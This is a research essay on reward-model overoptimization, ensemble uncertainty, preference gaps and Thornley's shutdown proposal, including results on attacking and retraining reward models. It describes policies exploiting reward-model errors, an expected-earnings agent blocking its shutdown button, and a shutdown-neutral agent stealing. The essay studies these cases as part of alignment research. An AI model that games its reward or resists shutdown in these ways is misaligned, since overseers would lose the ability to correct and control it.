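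- Summaries of forum posts doubled in length and copied far more from the original. Annotators had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped little on this task, probably because every model rewarded the same easy strategy of writing less.

The length problem exaggerates a tendency in the labels, so any model trained on those labels could learn it. The labels didn't favour lists, so more varied pretraining might produce a model that doesn't overrate them. But it can't correct a bias that annotators put into the data.

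Other experiments had more favourable results. Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimization with cautious ensembles and a small KL penalty, and Zhai and colleagues did so with an uncertainty penalty. Ahmed and colleagues found that the minimum over three heads on a shared backbone continued to work well over 15 passes of PPO. But all three experiments used a gold reward model in place of people, and Ahmed and colleagues took theirs from the same family of language models as the ensemble. If the gold model rewards lists as much as the ensemble does, a policy that writes lists everywhere appears to improve.

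The favourable experiments are therefore good evidence that ensembles remove errors specific to one model. Eisenstein and colleagues have better evidence about shared errors, because they trained on human comparisons and inspected the outputs. Their reward models were small by current standards, so the exact rates are now of historical interest, but the disagreement between pretraining runs didn't disappear in their larger models.

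### Confidence far from the data

Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two outputs are nearly tied, and still underestimate it far from their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves a policy from the first region into the second, where all the models make the same extrapolation errors.

Suppose annotators compared summaries of 100 to 200 words and slightly preferred the longer ones. Each reward model learns to add about 0.01 to the score per word, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between models. A summary with 50 extra words then leads the shorter one by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. One with 1,000 extra words leads by 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The lead and the disagreement both grow twentyfold, so the lead stays at ten standard deviations. A rule that ranks a pair when the lead exceeds two standard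 deviations would choose the bloated summary instead of abstaining.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation wouldn't stop the policy from lengthening the summary either, unless the multiple were above 10. A variance penalty eventually would, since it grows with the square of the length, but with a weight of 0.5 the adjusted score keeps rising until the summary is 10,000 words too long. Measuring disagreement between predicted probabilities is worse. Models that put the long summary ahead by 9, 10 and 11 all give it a more than 99.98% chance of being preferred, so they seem to agree almost perfectly.

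According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness, and so do epistemic neural networks, which imitate an ensemble by feeding random numbers into one network. They recommend estimators that account for distance from the training data. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel does so fully. As an output moves away from the data, the uncertainty rises to a maximum and the predicted lead falls back towards zero. A Bayesian last layer does so only partly. Its uncertainty grows in unfamiliar directions, but the predicted lead can grow just as fast, as in the length example. Both methods also depend on the backbone giving unfamiliar text an unfamiliar embedding.

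Miao and colleagues, who penalize distance in a compressed internal space, measure it with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $z$ represents the answer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model stood out as distant outliers. If the reference answers are normally distributed in that space, $d^2$ follows a known distribution. Developers can then flag any answer so distant that the reference policy would produce one like it less than 1% of the time, and stop training when the share of flagged answers climbs.

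Distance is a useful warning that doesn't depend on disagreement, but it has little to do with preference gaps. A reply recommending law and another recommending music may both be ordinary, and if annotators are torn between them, no measure of distance will show it.

### Does disagreement predict error at all?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested how good the uncertainty signal was before any optimization against it. They trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, then used them to select further comparisons to train on. At each step the ensemble selected one of 16 random comparisons, until it had 4,096. Selecting the comparison on which the members disagreed most did no better than selecting at random.

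To find out why, they trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, using that model's labels, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in error. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, so good calibration on familiar data does not mean that disagreement identifies the mistakes.

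Gleave and Irving blame the common starting point. They gave each member its own random final layer and fine-tuned the whole network, but they started every member from the same pretrained model. They conjecture that staying close to that model makes learning efficient but also makes the members alike. The later results on pretraining seeds support their explanation. However, Gleave and Irving tested only one task and didn't train a policy against the ensemble.

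Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that uncertainty tracked quality much more closely on adversarial answers than on ordinary ones. They trained two reward models on a gold model's labels, varying only the random seed. On ordinary answers, the correlation between uncertainty and true quality was −0.05, so penalizing uncertainty there mostly adds noise. The correlation was −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to exploit one model while finding answers that the other scored badly. This result therefore covers only errors that the two models did not share.

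### Tests under longer training

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tracked a reward model's accuracy as a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against it. They called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that was essentially impossible at that point given the reward model's training data. The share of unsupported answers rose during training. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones.

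Dai and colleagues found that ensembles of four reward models still suffered from overoptimization, whether they used the minimum score or a variance penalty. Their own method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. With this method, the gold score kept rising whether the reward model had 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters. However, the reward model was wrong on about a quarter of supported comparisons, and a policy can exploit those errors using only supported tokens.

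In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 8-billion-parameter reward models. A language model compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's, and the policy won 14.6% of the time before PPO.

| Reward used in training | Steps before decline | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
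| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean of five minus 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by 40% but barely changed the peak. The variance penalty didn't delay the decline any longer than plain averaging did. One reason may be that the ensemble's uncertainty was about the same on familiar conversations as on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese.

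Sun and colleagues instead use a head that outputs a normal distribution for each answer's reward. Their measure of uncertainty is the average overlap between that distribution and those of other recent answers. For two distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the overlap is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This did best in their test, but it has an obvious loophole. If all the other answers score alike, one that scores four standard deviations higher has an overlap of only 0.14 with them, so it counts as nearly certain. With their penalty weight of 10, its penalty falls from 10 to 1.4, so a badly overrated answer gets a smaller penalty than an ordinary one.

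A statistical guarantee doesn't stop optimization from exploiting errors in the uncertainty signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of reward intervals so that a chosen share of held-out answers, say 90%, have true rewards inside them. The guarantee assumes that new answers are exchangeable with the held-out ones, as if both were drawn from the same pool. Training breaks this assumption by changing the policy. Choosing among several answers can also break it, even if the policy stays fixed. If the true reward lies below the interval for 5% of answers, a batch of 16 contains at least one such answer 56% of the time, and choosing the answer with the highest lower bound favours these answers.

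In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained the largest policy in these tests, with 14 billion parameters, on human preferences at three levels of caution. They then trained each version on mathematics problems against the average score of three small reward models. They report that the most cautious version showed the most overoptimization and that the reward models disagreed most about its answers. This evidence is weak, partly because with only three settings, a perfect ordering in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in six. For most of training, the gap between reward and true accuracy, each relative to its starting value, was also negative, which is the opposite of overoptimization. The training never penalized the policy for disagreement among the reward models, so the experiment can't show whether such a penalty would have kept working.

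No published work appears to test an uncertainty penalty on a frontier model, or over the very long reinforcement learning runs that developers now use for reasoning. No one seems to have checked whether disagreement still predicts error after a policy has trained for a long time against a penalty on that disagreement. Results with small models suggest that penalties postpone the decline, but they give no basis for estimating how long the delay would be at a larger scale.

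### Attacking the reward model and retraining it

If optimization finds a reward model's errors, developers can use it to look for them deliberately. Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacking policy to maximize

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y),$$

where $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ is a second model's score and $\lambda$ is greater than 1. An answer also has to score higher on the target than the starting policy's average. Each attack counted as successful if the target preferred the attacking answer to an ordinary one and human judges disagreed.

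| Target | Successful attacks | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | Nonsense in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | No punctuation |

Training a policy for too long on the target's score alone succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. So even very large reward models have glaring errors, and a second model can help find them. The attacks mostly didn't work on the other targets, which is encouraging for ensembles. But the method selects answers that a second model scores badly, so it can't show how many errors the models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss answers that every model overrates.

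They then added about 1,000 of the successful attacks to the training data as rejected answers and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but this took three times the usual compute. This is the closest recent test of retraining a reward model in response to optimization, though the retraining happens between training runs. Christiano and colleagues retrained theirs while the policy was learning, but on games and simulated robots.

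This kind of retraining can turn a preference gap into a ranking. It needs no human labels because it assumes that the disputed answer is worse. Suppose the target strongly favours a reply recommending music and the second model strongly dislikes it. People might decline to rank that reply against one recommending law, but the procedure would record a clear preference for law.

### When every model is wrong together

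A unanimity rule avoids that conversion and is very good at blocking independent errors. If five models each rank 10% of pairs wrongly, independently of one another, all five are wrong on only one pair in 100,000. The rule doesn't block errors that all the models share. If they all badly overrate the same 1% of answers, adding more models of the same kind won't lower that figure. A search through 64 answers finds at least one of these overrated answers 47% of the time, and a search through 1,000 almost always does.

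The two reward models from the careers example show what this does to a gap. Under unanimity, they left the law reply $A$ and the music reply $B$ unranked. Now suppose both models overrate an enthusiastic tone by 4 points, and the policy learns to write an enthusiastic version of the music reply, $B^*$:

| Reply | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 6 | 2 |
| $B$ | 3 | 5 |
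| $B^*$ | 7 | 9 |

Both models now rank $B^*$ above $A$, by 1 and by 7. The average lead of 4 exceeds the standard deviation of 3, so the confidence rule with a threshold of one standard deviation also ranks $B^*$ first. The worst-case objective, which protected the gap between $A^+$ and $B$, also fails here because moving probability from $A$ to $B^*$ improves the score under every model in the set. The policy therefore ends up recommending music to everyone.

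If the policy can make the law reply equally enthusiastic, that version scores 10 and 6, and the pair is unranked again. A shared error closes a gap only when it favours one side, so a shared bias towards lists may harm the quality of replies more than the gaps between them. An error tied to the content is more dangerous, because if both models have learned to overrate advice to follow one's passion, changing the law reply's style won't bring it level.

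Requiring unanimity has an advantage over averaging here because a single model without the error is enough to restore the preference gap, whereas one such model among ten would hardly change the mean. Developers could try to include such a model by using different labels and a different pretraining run, but they would need human judgments or another outside check to know whether it lacked the error.

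## Does a system that acts only on unanimous rankings keep its gaps?

When reward models disagree about whether law or music is the better career, the unanimity rule gives no ranking, but a system that has to act will still recommend one or continue with its existing plan. The preference gap remains in practice only if the method the system uses to choose doesn't work like a ranking.

### Staying with the status quo

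Bewley settles such choices with an assumption called inertia. A person has a status quo, such as a current plan, and leaves it only for something they prefer. Someone with a gap between law and music stays at whichever school they already attend, law school or conservatory, even if the other offers them a place. Rationality doesn't require inertia, since moving to an incomparable alternative would be just as rational. Bewley assumes it because choices between incomparable options would otherwise be arbitrary.

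Inertia makes gaps visible in behaviour. Suppose a bet pays \$1 if some event happens, and a person puts the event's probability anywhere from 40% to 60%. They will buy the bet for less than 40 cents and, if they own it, sell it for more than 60. At prices in between they keep whatever they have. Someone who put the probability at exactly 50% would buy at 49 cents and sell at 51.

Bewley also describes, but doesn't adopt, the view that choice cannot separate indifference from incomparability. Someone who chooses law over music either would or would not take a small bribe to switch. If we count either response as a preference, we can't call the options incomparable. Bewley instead treats preferences as explaining only some choices. Under inertia, we could look for a gap by testing whether a law student refuses a small bribe to switch to music and a music student refuses a small bribe to switch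 to law. This evidence is imperfect, because people who simply dislike change would also refuse.

The reference policy seems to play a similar role in training with a KL penalty, because it determines the odds between replies with equal effective rewards. This comparison is inferred from the formula for the optimal policy, and Bewley does not make it.

The resemblance is limited because, under inertia, an alternative has no effect unless every belief favours it, whereas with a KL penalty any lead in effective reward shifts the odds a little. These small shifts can accumulate if developers train in rounds and use each round's policy as the reference for the next. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 1.1 in one round and by about 7.4 over 20 rounds.

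### The money pump

The standard objection to preference gaps is that they let an agent trade its way to a worse position. Suppose an AI agent handles job offers for a client and holds an offer in law with a pay rise, $L^+$. Someone offers to swap it for a job in music, $M$. The agent has a preference gap between the two, so it may accept. It can then swap $M$ for the law job without the pay rise, $L$, and may accept again because it also has a gap between $M$ and $L$. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with $L$ when it could have kept $L^+$. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

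If the agent tosses a coin at each step, it ends up with $L$ a quarter of the time. An agent indifferent between $L^+$ and $M$ would avoid this outcome, because it would prefer $M$ to $L$ and refuse the second swap.

Inertia blocks this pump at the first swap, but it can also make the agent miss an improvement. If the agent starts with $L$ and could swap it for $M$, then $M$ for $L^+$, inertia rules out the first swap, so the agent never reaches $L^+$, the better job. Bewley gives a related example of a borrower who ignores a small chance that someone will later offer insurance. Borrowing slightly more at the start and planning to buy the insurance if offered would have been better under every belief the borrower considered plausible.

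### Would such a system complete its preferences?

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that missed improvements like this would lead a system to close its gaps. They treat a system with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with a complete ranking and a veto over every trade. The two reward models from the earlier example can serve as the subagents. They score the law reply $A$ at 6 and 2, the music reply $B$ at 3 and 5, and the improved law reply $A^+$ at 6.5 and 2.5.

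Suppose the committee holds $A$ and can trade it for $B$, then $B$ for $A^+$. The first subagent vetoes the first trade because its score would fall from 6 to 3. Yet both subagents would gain 0.5 if they agreed in advance to make both trades. When they don't know which trades they will be offered, they can agree on a lottery over which ones to accept that shifts probability from $A$ to $A^+$. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents will tend to make such contracts until their joint preferences are complete. The system would then act as if it had a single utility function, even though nobody had combined the scores.

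Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who wants to use gaps to make AI safer, replies that this argument assumes a myopic veto rule, under which the system judges each trade without considering later ones. A system that looks ahead can accept $B$ as a step towards $A^+$ without ranking $A$ against $B$. If offered only $A$ and $B$, it could still choose either.

Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades will come. Thornley answers by treating the first trade as a gamble. If the second trade has a 50% chance of appearing, accepting $B$ gives an even chance of ending with $B$ or $A^+$. The first reward model assigns 4.75 to that gamble and 6 to $A$, while the second assigns 3.75 to the gamble and 2 to $A$. Because the models disagree, the gamble and $A$ are unranked, and neither choice is a mistake.

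A myopic agent wouldn't notice that it had missed $A^+$, so it would have no reason to change its preferences. But a designer or a training process could change them from outside, and Thornley grants that gradient descent might do so. Whether changing them helps depends on which trades are common. Suppose that half the time only choosing $B$ leads to an offer of $A^+$, and half the time only choosing $A$ leads to an offer of an improved $B$. A myopic agent then misses an improvement half the time whichever it favours. If the first situation arises 60% of the time, committing the agent to $B$ reduces the misses to 40%, which creates a modest training incentive to rank $B$ above $A$.

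*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that gaps need not make an agent worse off. Under Petersen's rule, the agent chooses a plan that is still acceptable and is not worse than any acceptable plan that was available earlier. An agent that gave up $L^+$ for $M$ must therefore refuse to swap $M$ for $L$, because $L$ is worse than $L^+$. An agent that follows this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another available one, provided its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. This holds even under uncertainty if the agent plans backwards from its last possible choice, but backward planning without the condition about earlier plans does not guarantee it.

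The theorems show that an agent can avoid dominated plans without completing its preferences, but they don't settle the dispute over whether it will come to behave as if it had completed them. After giving up $L^+$ for $M$, the agent reliably refuses $L$, which looks like a preference for music over law. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of plan was still arbitrary.

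That defence works less well when the agent meets options it had never considered. Petersen shows, for a simplified version of this case without chance events, that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how complete the preferences can become in practice, and that some sets of options always stay unranked.

Thornley is more worried in *The Shutdown Problem*, and expects agents that face a wide enough variety of choices to end up behaving as if their preferences were complete. Thornley adds that agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences but may have none to protect their gaps. An agent that prefers law to music would be worse off, by its current preferences, if someone reversed that ranking. If it has a gap between the two instead, acquiring a ranking leads it to choose something it already found acceptable.

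### Why shutdown needs lasting gaps

Thornley is interested in gaps because of the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The difficulty has the same form as in the example of law, music and the pay rise. Suppose an agent prefers earning \$2 before a late shutdown to earning \$1 before one. If its preferences are complete, an early shutdown can tie with at most one of these and must rank above or below the other. With many possible earnings, the agent almost always has some reason to influence the button.

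Thornley therefore proposes agents with a preference gap between any two courses of action that end in shutdown at different times. They would have preferences only between courses of the same length. When the time of shutdown is uncertain, such an agent should prefer one action to another if it does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for some. Thornley calls this Timestep Dominance and illustrates it with a choice between leaving the button alone and blocking it:

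| Action | Earnings if shutdown comes early | Earnings if shutdown comes late | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected earnings blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone because doing so earns more whichever of the two shutdown times occurs. This agent's rule works much like the unanimity rule, with shutdown times in place of reward models.

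Gaps that depend on uncertainty would not be enough here. Suppose an agent has a gap between early and late shutdown only because its reward models disagree about the value of running longer. If more data brought them into agreement, the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it. Thornley accepts that some gaps depend on uncertainty but denies that all do.

A large enough reward would also close a gap based on disagreement. Adding a little more than 3 to both scores of reply $A$ makes it beat $B$ under both reward models. Thornley needs gaps that no improvement can close, because otherwise a profitable enough future would give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley admits that a large enough improvement can close people's gaps between careers, but sees no reason why an artificial agent's gaps should have a maximum size.

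This indifference to rewards for staying on can make an agent behave badly in ordinary situations. Suppose stealing earns an agent \$2 now and makes immediate shutdown 99% likely, while honest work earns \$1 and makes it 1% likely. If later earnings are the same, stealing earns more whether shutdown comes now or later, so the agent steals. Thornley accepts this because people could shut the agent down and retrain it.

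### Training a gap directly

To create such gaps, Thornley proposes reducing the reward for repeated choices. The agent goes through a series of episodes in the same environment, and developers erase its memory after each one. They multiply its reward in each episode by $\lambda^n$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and $n$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen the same episode length in the series. Without memory, the agent can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to choose at random.

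The details of the reward determine whether the result is a gap. Take a series of two episodes in which a short run pays 1 and a long run pays $R$. If the agent chooses the long run with probability $p$, its expected total reward is

$$2(1-p) + 2pR - (1-\lambda)\big[(1-p)^2 + Rp^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{1 + (R-1)/(1-\lambda)}{1+R},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With $R = 1$ the agent picks each length half the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, raising $R$ to 1.2 moves $p$ to 64%, and raising it to 2 makes the agent choose the long run every time. So an improvement can still create a preference. Developers can prevent this by dividing the reward for each run by the most the agent could have earned in a run of that length. The best run of each length then pays 1, and $p$ stays at one half however large the difference in raw earnings.

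In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested the method on simple agents in gridworlds, small grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. The agents learned to choose randomly between run lengths and to pursue their goals effectively within each length. The published version calls this "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents.

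*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to deep reinforcement learning agents and two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both properties generalized after training.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) explains how Cullen and colleagues score gridworld agents that collect coins and can press a button to lengthen the run. They measure neutrality as the entropy of the run lengths the agent chooses. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measure usefulness as the number of coins the agent collects, divided by the most it could expect in a run of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

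Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still lose a lot. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, a perfectly neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. The difference grows without limit as the long run's yield increases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. For someone who wants a gap, though, this loss is a sign of success, because the agent keeps choosing at random even when one option becomes far better.

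These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a gap when developers reward the gap directly. They don't show that a gap in a reward model would carry over to a policy. The developers also knew in advance which options should stay unranked, because they could measure the length of a run. To do the same for replies about careers, they would first have to identify the pairs that people decline to rank.

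### Language models and unranked options

A policy may favour one reply over another even if its reward model left the pair unranked. The policy has to give every reply some probability, and training on other pairs changes the weights that determine those probabilities. For example, a policy that learns to prefer confident advice may become more likely to recommend whichever career it usually describes more confidently.

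Language models also tend to supply rankings when they reason about other people's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, all since superseded. In one task, a prompt gave a person's ranking of 50 items and asked which of two bundles the person preferred. If one bundle contains the person's first and tenth choices and the other contains the second and third, the ranking doesn't settle which one the person prefers, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

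The models almost never gave that answer. They were tested on three kinds of ranking, for twelve combinations of model and ranking in all. When one bundle was clearly better, accuracy was 100% in eleven combinations and 85% in the other. When the bundles were incomparable, accuracy was never above 20%. In at least 80% of those cases, the models chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had more than 20. Few responses described this rule as an assumption. Letting the models write code didn't help, because they built the same rule into their programs.

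Another task gave the models 150 pairwise preferences among 100 items and asked about two of the items. Some pairs could be compared through a nine-step chain, and others had no chain. The models either answered freely or chose from a list that included "not enough information".

| Model | Comparable, free answer | Comparable, from a list | Incomparable, free answer | Incomparable, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
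| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The high scores on incomparable pairs partly reflect models calling too many pairs incomparable. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b often stopped searching before finding a chain, so they also called most of the comparable pairs incomparable. Offering the extra option made Claude abstain on every incomparable pair, but also on many pairs it had previously ranked correctly. Only Gemini, when choosing from the list, reliably told the two kinds of pair apart.

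Hosseini and colleagues tested reasoning about preferences stated in a prompt, so the results don't show whether the models have gaps of their own. They do matter when a language model serves as a judge or acts for a user. If a user's instructions leave two options unranked, the model may rank them by a rule the user never accepted. Hosseini and colleagues also cite *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which found that models don't reproduce the indecision people express over hard moral choices.

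### A sweetening test for trained policies

Developers could find out whether a policy keeps a gap by running the sweetening test at several levels of optimization. They would start with replies $A$ and $B$ that people decline to rank, and an improved reply $A^+$ that people prefer to $A$ but still decline to rank against $B$. They would train several policies from the same reference policy, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and test each policy on all three pairs.

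Comparing the probabilities that a policy gives the three replies to a single prompt would not work, because

$$\log\frac{\pi(A^+)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi(A^+)}{\pi(A)} + \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}.$$

If training makes $A^+$ more likely relative to $A$ without changing the odds between $A$ and $B$, it must also make $A^+$ more likely relative to $B$. A log probability is a single score, so it cannot represent a gap any better than a reward can.

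The test should instead present two options at a time and ask the policy to choose. Each pair then has its own prompt, and the equation no longer constrains the results. Each choice needs a fresh conversation, since an agent following Petersen's rule would refuse some options because of what it had turned down earlier. Developers should also swap the order of the options, in case the policy favours whichever comes first. As optimization increases, the choices should change as follows:

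| What the policy has | $A^+$ or $A$ | $A$ or $B$ | $A^+$ or $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference gap | Increasingly $A^+$ | No change | No change |
| Indifference | Increasingly $A^+$ | No change | Increasingly $A^+$ |
| A clear preference for $B$ | Increasingly $A^+$ | Increasingly $B$ | Increasingly $B$ |

Testing at only one value of $\beta$ could be misleading. Suppose training uses the mean of the two reward models, which puts $A^+$ ahead of $B$ by 0.5, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. Under the usual formula, the trained policy picks $A^+$ 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 0.25$ and over 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. With 30 trials, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, which makes 62% hard to distinguish from 50%, so a developer who tested only at $\beta = 1$ could easily mistake indifference for a gap.

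The gridworld experiments come closest to this test. Neutral agents keep choosing at random even when one run length offers more coins, but the reward in those experiments favours random choice. Hosseini and colleagues tested finished models on preferences stated in a prompt. Neither study starts with a pair that a reward model left unranked and checks whether the policy comes to rank it as optimization gets stronger.
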